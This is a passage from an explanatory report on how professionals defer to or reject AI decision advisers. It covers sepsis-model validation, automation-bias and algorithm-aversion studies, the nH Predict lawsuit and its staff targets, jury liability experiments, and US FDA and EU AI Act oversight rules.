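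Results at individual sites could be much worse than the average. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the first version of the model caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Some of the variation between sites is related to the mix of patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The model may therefore be least useful in hospitals with the sickest patients.

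Results also change over time at the same site. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* reports that during the first wave of COVID-19, the number of daily sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. The model was the same, but the hospitals had cancelled routine operations and were treating much sicker patients. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained about how many they were getting.

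Van Calster and colleagues put the general argument in the title of a 2023 paper, *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model*. A test shows how one version of a model performed on one group of patients, in one period, with one way of recording the outcome. When any of these changes, the organisation needs to test again. Such changes include a software update, a new cut-off or a new department, as well as the gradual changes that monitoring after adoption is meant to catch.

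Small organisations can fairly object that they will never have enough cases. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group, which serve rural or isolated areas, had 102 cases of Sepsis-3 between them in five and a half months, an average of 51 each. A builder with six projects a year has far fewer cases. Small organisations still have several options.

A group of small hospitals or credit unions can pool results. In the study by Wong and colleagues, each site ran the same analysis on its own patients and shared only the results, so no patient data left the hospitals. Organizations that do this should choose partners with similar cases and look at each site's figures before averaging them, since the cut-offs in that study ranged from 14 to 37.

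Hospitals can run the silent trial for longer. A hospital with 50 cases in five and a half months will have more than 100 within a year, but if the adviser changes during that year, the trial would have to start again.

Small hospitals can measure whatever doesn't depend on rare outcomes. They can run the adviser for a few weeks without showing doctors its scores, which is long enough to count alerts per shift, find missing inputs and see whether scores arrive before or after doctors' orders. They also have many patients without the outcome, so they can estimate specificity well.

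Even a small test can detect a large failure. Suppose a supplier claims that its adviser catches 60% of cases, but the adviser catches only 8 of 25 cases in a hospital's test. If the claim were true for that hospital, fewer than 1 in 200 such tests would give a result this bad. The hospital can't say whether the true figure is 20% or 50%, but it has enough evidence to reject the claim. If the adviser had caught 15 of the 25, the hospital would know much less, because the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. It would have to rely mostly on results from similar hospitals, and tell its staff that nobody has properly tested the adviser on patients like theirs.

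## How users come to defer

Warning staff that an AI adviser is unproven may not stop them from following it. People tend to trust an AI adviser from the start, and ordinary working conditions help sustain that trust. The adviser may have been right recently, its number may be the first one users see, or users may be unsure or short of time. The results may also seem to confirm the advice even when it is wrong.

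### A run of correct advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how an adviser's track record changes what people do. University students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, one at a time, and could change their answers. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others.

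In one experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

| The chatbot's first four answers | Students who saw the right answer after each conversation | Students who never saw it |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

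Students who saw the right answers learned whether to trust the chatbot. Students who didn't see them followed a chatbot that had been wrong four times (48%) at least as readily as one that had been right four times (38%), and the difference could be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high without having to be earned, and falls when people see errors. This fits most of their results, but a confirmed record of success also seems to increase trust. The accurate chatbot talked 67% of students out of a correct answer when they knew it had been right before, compared with 38% when they didn't know this.

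A short run of successes is weak evidence that an adviser is reliable. Suppose a radiologist checks an adviser's first ten suggestions and finds them all correct. If $p$ is the adviser's error rate, solving $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$, the equation behind the rule of three, gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 26%, so an adviser that is wrong a quarter of the time could still produce such a run. Long runs are also easy to achieve when the outcome is rare. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, software that called every patient free of sepsis would have about a 23% chance of being right 20 times in a row.

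Outside experiments, users rarely find out soon whether the advice was right. A loan may default three years after the officer approved it, when nobody remembers what the adviser recommended. Most users' situation is therefore closer to the right-hand column of the table.

### Low confidence, lack of time and a number seen first

In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues made the fifth question one the student was unsure about. About 90% of students who never saw the right answers switched to the chatbot's answer, whatever its record. Far fewer switched in the later experiment, where students were defending an answer they were confident about.

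It makes sense to take advice when unsure if the advice is right more often than one's own guess. But when students were unsure, the chatbot was just as persuasive arguing for a false answer as for a true one. The first conversation, by contrast, was always about a question the student felt confident answering. When the chatbot disagreed with students in that conversation, 84% switched if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. They apparently knew enough about those questions to notice some of the bad arguments. Users therefore defer most when they are least able to detect a mistake, which is also when they are most likely to consult an adviser.

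Lack of time has a similar effect. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 5% of cases, an officer handles 40 cases a day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking every case would take nearly seven hours and uncover about two errors. Most people would stop checking, and their manager might well agree. Direct evidence on workload is limited, however. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports, in its review of earlier research, that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, but none of the experiments described here compared busy users with unhurried ones.

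Anchoring is people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they saw first. Suppose a doctor would have put a patient's risk at 10%, but she sees the AI adviser's estimate of 30% first and settles on 20%. Moving halfway is reasonable if the adviser is about as accurate as she is. It is anchoring if she would have moved just as far towards a number she knew was meaningless. To tell these apart, researchers would have to show some users a meaningless number, which the studies below didn't do. The studies show that people move towards advice they see first, but not how much of that movement is anchoring.

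### When the advice shapes the evidence

One might still expect users to notice a bad adviser eventually, because their own cases would contradict its advice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians do in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited doctors online and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with an experimental drug of unproven effectiveness. The disease and the drug were fictitious, so the doctors could not rely on earlier knowledge.

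Each physician saw 60 patients in random order. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the AI's label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

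The labels were meaningless. In Experiment 1, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of label. Vinas and colleagues treat the difference, 50, as the correct effectiveness rating for both groups. The 105 physicians in the analysis gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

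It is easy to see how the label could seem right. If a physician treats a share $t$ of a group, the expected share who recover is

$$0.7t + 0.2(1-t) = 0.2 + 0.5t$$

With $t = 0.893$, this gives about 65%, or 19 recoveries among 30 patients. With $t = 0.557$, it gives about 48%, or 14 recoveries. The typical physician therefore saw more recoveries in the group the AI had called sensitive, but only because the physician had treated more of that group. The drug would have cured the five extra patients who stayed ill in the other group.

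In Experiment 2, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The 118 physicians in the analysis, who had accepted a false label, gave the drug to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively.

The next table shows what the average physician could expect to see in each experiment, calculated from these treatment rates.

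| | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high" | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Experiment 1, "low" | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 |
| Experiment 2, "high" | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 21.0 |
| Experiment 2, "low" | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 21.0 |

Total recoveries were the same in both groups of the second experiment, so they can't explain its result. But the number of patients who took the drug and then recovered differed, with about 16 in one group and 8 in the other. Someone who remembers these patients and forgets those who recovered without the drug will think that it works, and that it works better in the first group. Physicians who treated more "low sensitivity" patients did rate the drug higher for that group, though Vinas and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove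 which one caused the other.

A loan officer has an even harder task than these physicians, who treated more than half of the "low sensitivity" patients in Experiment 1 and so had the evidence they needed to correct the label. An officer who rejects every applicant the adviser marks as risky never learns whether any of them would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem again, but here the outcomes are missing because of the adviser's own advice.

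### How far the physicians were at fault

The physicians' trust in the labels may have been partly reasonable. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that, with an unfamiliar disease and no medical history, deferring to the AI might be a sensible response rather than a bias. Doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told these doctors whether anyone had validated the AI, and they may well have assumed that someone had. The researchers also warn that the task was artificial, that participants reported their own profession, and that the results may not carry over to a clinic, where doctors know much more about each patient.

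The small samples in Experiment 1 support this defence. The fair test of the label compares recovery rates among treated patients, about 27 in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, the two rates one physician saw would typically differ by about 14 percentage points by chance. A physician who believed the label at first could reasonably have kept believing there was some difference. But chance would favour each group equally often, so it doesn't explain why the average rating was 18.5 points higher for one of them.

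The defence is weaker for Experiment 2. The average physician treated about 35 of the 60 patients and left about 25 untreated, and roughly 70% of each group recovered. A large benefit would have been hard to miss in these figures. But calling patients "highly sensitive" to a drug implies that the drug works, so the label may have discouraged physicians from asking whether it did.

Some physicians may also have taken "effectiveness" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered. The right answer would then be 70 in both experiments, and the "high sensitivity" group's ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 would be nearly correct. Their apparent belief in a useless drug would partly reflect a misunderstanding of the question. The "low sensitivity" group's ratings would still be about 20 points too low, so the false label affected ratings on either reading.

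In Experiment 1, physicians who considered the classification reliable, or who were positive about AI in general, didn't follow the labels significantly more than the other physicians. An organisation therefore can't identify the people most likely to over-rely on an adviser by asking them how much they trust it.

### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

A realistic case gives a doctor much more to work with than a label does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references.

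Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of them. According to the trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, these errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

Graders who didn't know which advice a physician had received scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Physicians averaged 84.9% with unchanged advice and 73.3% with altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The altered advice was faulty in only three of the six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points.

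Because the researchers planted the errors, the trial is evidence about physicians, not about the accuracy of ChatGPT-4o or any later model. Few hospitals would adopt an adviser that was wrong in half its cases. A more accurate adviser would mislead users less often, but they might also check it less.

The trial may show only the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A false lead from a colleague or a textbook may also worsen a doctor's diagnosis. To establish automation bias, researchers would have to show that doctors give advice more weight because it comes from a machine. The trial can't show this because it had no group that received the same errors from a human.

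Some evidence supports the objection. In an earlier study, Vinas and colleagues gave members of the public the same kind of false patient labels without describing them as the work of an AI, and found the same pattern. Wrong advice can also mislead professionals without any AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on courts in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow those that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders, but discounted those that were too harsh.

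The best evidence that people defer more to an AI than to a person is the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good track record also helped the AI more than it helped the humans. But the human advisers were other participants, who probably argued less fluently than a language model. In the experiment with confident students, a message giving only the AI's answer persuaded 17%, compared with 42% for a full conversation. Much of the AI's influence therefore seems to come from its arguments, and a person who argued equally well might be just as persuasive. A direct test would give two groups of doctors the same wrong advice in the same words, telling one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague.

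The objection is therefore a good reason not to cite the trial as proof of automation bias. It matters less to a hospital deciding whether to rely on its doctors to catch an adviser's mistakes, because the physicians in the trial had training, time and other references, and the adviser's mistakes still made their diagnoses worse.

### How much experience helps

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. In the experiment, 27 radiologists each assigned 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale for breast images. For each image, they first saw a category that supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the supposed AI a good record, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

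| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no difference between a beginner and an expert. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group was then right less than half the time. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that this group averaged more than 15 years in practice. The group had only five members, so its exact accuracy on those cases is uncertain.

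The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. A later study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham measured this, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The errors were the tool's own rather than planted by the researchers.

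The test set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The typical reader caught about ten of these (71%) when working alone, but only five or six (39%) with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these images slightly less closely when the tool was on. They apparently took the absence of a warning to mean there was nothing to find.

False alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39%, compared with 21% when they worked alone. Readers can examine an unnecessary mark and reject it, but nothing on the screen prompts them to question a missed cancer. This was a pilot study with only ten readers, and everyone read without the tool first, so practice could explain some of the change, though it seems unlikely to have made readers worse at finding cancer.

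### When people reject the advice

Users also make the opposite mistake through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than the alternative. An influential 2015 paper found that people forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a human's, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). One explanation, from *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, is that people expect a machine to be perfect, so they take a single error as proof that it doesn't work, but excuse a person's error as the result of circumstances.

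This reaction can lead to more mistakes. Suppose an adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a loan officer in 70. An officer who sees one bad prediction and ignores the adviser from then on will make 20 more mistakes in every 100 cases than if they had followed it. But not every loss of trust is aversion. The students who stopped following a chatbot after watching it fail four times out of four were learning correctly.

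A well-calibrated adviser is especially vulnerable to this reaction. If it predicts a 10% risk of default for each of 100 borrowers and ten of them default, its predictions were accurate, but each default may look like a mistake to the officer who approved the loan.

Other studies have found the reverse of aversion, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. A widely noted 2019 paper reported that people preferred advice from an algorithm to the same kind of advice from a person. Two recent reviews try to reconcile these results. According to MIT, one by Qin, Lu and colleagues combined 163 studies and found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and they don't think the task calls for personal treatment. They tend to favour AI for detecting fraud, for example, but not for therapy, job interviews or medical diagnosis.

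*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 people over two decades of consumer research. On average, people were slightly averse to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be more favourable than one responding to the alternative about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years.

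Both reviews draw heavily on studies of people's opinions of AI or their preferences between options, and these may be a poor guide to how people use advice at work. For example, a patient may want a human doctor, but that doctor may still accept whatever the software suggests.

Users can also tend to reject advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The researchers counted every failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion, but some participants may simply have been confident in their own answer.

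It is unclear whether experts are more averse to algorithmic advice than other people. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes aversion as often stronger among experts in a field, and Medical Economics makes the same claim about physicians. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, however, cites research in which expertise weakened or even reversed aversion. The mammography results suggest one reason for the disagreement. An expert who rejects more advice may be rejecting more of the wrong advice, and this skill would look like aversion in a study that counts only rejections.

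### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Some of the most useful evidence comes from a technical fault in a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the workers who answer its child-maltreatment hotline in 2016. The tool scores each case from 1 to 20, based on how likely it is that a child will later be taken into care or that someone will report the family again. When the predicted risk of being taken into care was high enough, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the fault had given the tool some incorrect inputs, so some workers had seen the wrong score.

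De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with those the tool should have shown. The workers' decisions followed the tool's scores more closely after it arrived, so they hadn't ignored it. But they investigated only 66% of the cases it labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake.

Workers rejected 43% of the mistaken labels, but they also rejected 34% of all mandatory labels, so many of those rejections came from a general willingness to disagree with the tool. They still investigated more than half of the families it had wrongly flagged. They would have investigated some of these families anyway, and nobody recorded what they would have decided without the score, so this share is not a rate of over-reliance.

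The workers were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the underrated ones, but for only 15% of the others. So the workers had been right to worry about many of these children, judging by the investigators' decisions as well as the corrected scores.

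With the mammograms, by contrast, readers missed the cancers that the AI had missed. The difference is probably due to what else the users knew. The radiologists and their software used the same image. The hotline workers had information from the caller that the tool lacked, and they could look up the family's records directly, which still showed the correct values for the tool's faulty inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

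A randomised trial in another American county suggests that such workers can do better with a score than without one. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of social workers access to a similar tool for a random selection of reported families. The teams could ignore it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of these decisions. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

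The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool led them to spend less effort looking up a family's history and more on what had changed in the family since. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they had to infer this from the data because the county could not legally let the algorithm decide.

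### Which conditions favour each response

Whether people follow an adviser seems to depend less on their opinion of AI than on what they can find out for themselves. They are most likely to accept wrong advice when they have no information that the adviser lacks and never learn how the case turned out. A radiologist with a single image and a junior doctor facing an unfamiliar disease are both in this position. People are also more likely to defer when the adviser errs by staying silent, because nothing prompts them to look again.

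People are more likely to reject advice when they have their own source of information, know how to do the job without the adviser, and have seen it make mistakes. The first two conditions help them reject advice that is wrong. Seeing mistakes can also lead them to reject good advice, even when the adviser is still more accurate than they are.

The type of question probably matters as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnosis, where someone could in principle check the answer now. Research on aversion has mostly concerned forecasts of what people will do, where even the best adviser is often wrong. Findings from one type of task may therefore be weak evidence about the other.

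A user can defer to an adviser on some decisions and lose trust in it on others. A loan officer may follow its rejections for years, because rejected applicants never get the chance to show they would have repaid, and then stop trusting its approvals after two borrowers default in the same week.

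## How employers, liability and law affect deference

A user may doubt the advice and still follow it because disagreeing means more work and a greater risk of blame. A loan officer who approves an applicant the adviser rejected may have to write a justification, and if the borrower defaults, she will have to defend the decision alone. If she turns the applicant down, nobody will ask her to explain. She would have this reason to defer even if she had no psychological tendency to trust the adviser too much.

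### nH Predict and the 1% target

Much of the evidence about such pressure concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older American will stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. naviHealth manages this care for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme for older people.

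nH Predict is a similar-case adviser. According to The Hospitalist, which summarises a lawsuit against the company, it compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of 6 million patients and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth disputes much of the lawsuit but agrees that the tool's estimates come from past patients.

Such an estimate is weak because it is based on how long patients stayed, which can differ from how long they needed care. Futurism reports that Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of health-care costs as a proxy for need, told the health news site STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". Some people leave a nursing home because they can't pay or their insurance stops. Suppose 50 of 100 similar patients needed 30 days but left after 20 when coverage ended, and the other 50 needed and stayed 20 days. The average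 stay would be 20 days, although the patients needed 25 on average.

Staff who knew their patients could have corrected for this, but their employer reportedly discouraged them from doing so. According to Ars Technica, documents obtained by STAT show that naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the projected days in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. One former case manager told STAT that naviHealth fired her both for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork, so her case alone doesn't show how strictly the company enforced the target.

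For a projected stay of 16.6 days, a 3% margin is about 12 hours and a 1% margin is about 4. STAT's summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, calls the 1% figure an overall target, which suggests that it applied to the average across patients. That would be only slightly looser. A manager with 50 patients projected to stay 17 days each would have a margin of 8.5 days on a total of 850. Ten extra days for one patient would exceed that margin unless another patient left early.

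Review by the company's physicians also seems to have failed as a check. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

A target like this also makes it impossible to validate the tool from its results. If staff time discharges to match the estimate, the estimate will look accurate whether or not patients were ready to leave. If developers later train the tool on those stays, it will learn to repeat its own earlier predictions.

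### The company's reply

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a planning aid. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that its predictions "are estimates only". The company's fullest account, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), describes care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, using the estimate to arrange things like home care and safety equipment before a patient goes home. In this account, a coordinator can approve more days, but only a physician, whom the company calls a medical director, can deny them. UnitedHealth says the physician applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and doesn't rely on nH Predict.

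In principle, this arrangement makes it easy to overrule an estimate that is too short, because a coordinator can approve more days without asking anyone. A penalty for missing the target would remove this advantage. According to the memorandum, coordinators also use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still qualifies. So even by the company's account, the estimate influences when coordinators consider ending coverage.

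At least one record is hard to reconcile with the claim that physicians don't rely on the tool. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, found that a naviHealth medical director had cited the tool's 16.6-day estimate when asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer denied payment two days later. However, the insurer was another naviHealth customer, not UnitedHealth, and a physician can cite a number without basing a decision on it.

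### What investigators have found

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The figures come from the company's own data, but they don't establish that nH Predict caused the increase. naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived with its software in 2019, and any of the three could have raised the denial rate.

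The Senate's figures also cover prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before care begins whether to pay. The best-known complaints, however, are about cutting off care already under way. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to deny prior authorisation. It also says coordinators have not used the tool in any part of that process since May 2023, which implies that some did before.

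In February 2024, Medicare's administrators told insurers that an algorithm may predict a patient's length of stay but that the prediction alone can't justify ending coverage. A physician could follow this rule by reading the patient's file and still have a reason to give the same answer as the algorithm.

### Where the lawsuit stands

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in November 2023. Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The original *Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used the 1% target to limit its employees' freedom to depart from the algorithm.

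A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims concern the company's written promise that physicians and clinical staff would make decisions about care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) leaves undecided whether nH Predict made those decisions instead. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated and paid, and on whether anyone designed the tool to replace physicians' judgement. The company does not have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code. The case may therefore reveal a good deal about pressure on staff but little about how accurate the tool's estimates were.

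In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations. Georgetown Law's list of filings up to 18 September 2026 includes no judgment and no ruling on whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients. In May, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for such a ruling and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may be pushed back, because in September the court asked both sides to propose extensions.

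The 90% error rate that many news reports attribute to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If that means 0.2% of denials, then of 10,000 denials, patients appealed 20 and won 18. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to almost 100%. This is the selective labels problem again. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so 90% is likely too high for denials as a whole. The figure also measures the insurer's decisions, not the tool's estimates of length of stay.

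### How jurors judge professionals who disagree with an AI

Professionals may also defer because they fear a lawsuit. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) argued that American law encourages doctors to ignore unusual advice from an AI, because a doctor who provides the usual standard of care is generally safe from liability. However, juries may judge such a doctor differently.

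In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), each of 2,000 American adults read one of four versions of a story in which an AI advised a doctor on treatment and the patient was harmed. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

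The most relevant study for radiology is Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. American adults read about a radiologist accused of missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682). The researchers randomly varied what the story said about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the patient who sued.

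| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its findings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

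Participants sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed 23 percentage points more often when the AI had found it than when the AI had missed it too. Telling them that half of the AI's findings were false alarms removed this difference for the bleed, but for cancer the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. A hospital that records its AI adviser's local error rates may therefore protect its staff as well as its patients, provided a court admits the figures as evidence.

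These participants answered alone, without hearing expert witnesses or debating with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. The radiologist was wrong in every scenario, and no scenario described a radiologist who followed a false alarm and put a healthy patient through an unnecessary operation, so the study can't show whether jurors would punish that too.

We can estimate how much the jurors' reaction should matter to a self-interested radiologist. Suppose one missed bleed in ten leads to a jury trial, and losing costs her 1,000 times as much as ordering another scan. If the AI flags a bleed that she thinks has probability $p$, ignoring it costs her on average

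$$p \times 0.1 \times 0.729 \times 1{,}000 = 72.9p$$

She will order the scan when this exceeds 1, that is, when $p$ is above 1.4%. If the AI had found nothing, her threshold would be 2%, so the jurors' reaction alone makes only a modest difference. But a lawyer can show a jury the flag in the record, so the flag may also make a lawsuit more likely. If it doubled the chance of a trial, her threshold would fall to about 0.7%.

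Some of the extra scans will find bleeds, but her threshold for ordering one now depends on her own legal risk as well as on the patient's interests. She may order a scan that she believes will do the patient more harm than good, and the record will show only that she agreed with the AI.

### The American exemption for advice that doctors can check

Lawmakers often try to prevent over-reliance by requiring that a person be able to check the advice. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts certain decision-support tools, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The law sets four conditions:

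- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

A mammography tool fails the first condition even if its explanations are good. A similar-case tool for choosing a blood pressure drug is more likely to meet all four if it shows the doctor, in plain language, which past cases it used, how it reached its recommendation and what information was missing.

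The FDA recognises that a doctor with access to this information may not use it. In its guidance, the FDA treats urgency as worsening automation bias, because a doctor who has to act immediately has no time to review the information. It therefore generally still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a device. The previous version of the guidance, from 2022, gave sepsis alerts as an example.

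The January 2026 version is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation rather than a list of options. The FDA previously considered such software to fall outside the exemption. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against this software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change spares developers from adding poor alternatives, but a doctor who sees only one option has less reason to consider others.

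Companies have complained that the FDA is too strict, and in 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, asked it to withdraw the 2022 guidance, partly because the law doesn't mention time-critical decisions. The opposite criticism is that the exemption is too lenient because it depends on what a doctor could review. A supplier doesn't have to show that doctors do review the advice, or that they catch errors when they do.

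### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the developers of "high-risk" AI systems and the organisations that use them. These systems include those used for credit scoring and recruitment, some used in courts, and many medical devices.

Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

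In Article 26, the word "authority" is the most relevant to the kind of pressure reported at naviHealth. An employee who may override the adviser but will be disciplined for doing so too often has only formal authority. The act doesn't mention targets for agreement or penalties for overrides, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether Article 26 forbids them.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. An amending law moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The European Commission had argued that companies needed the delay because the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't ready.

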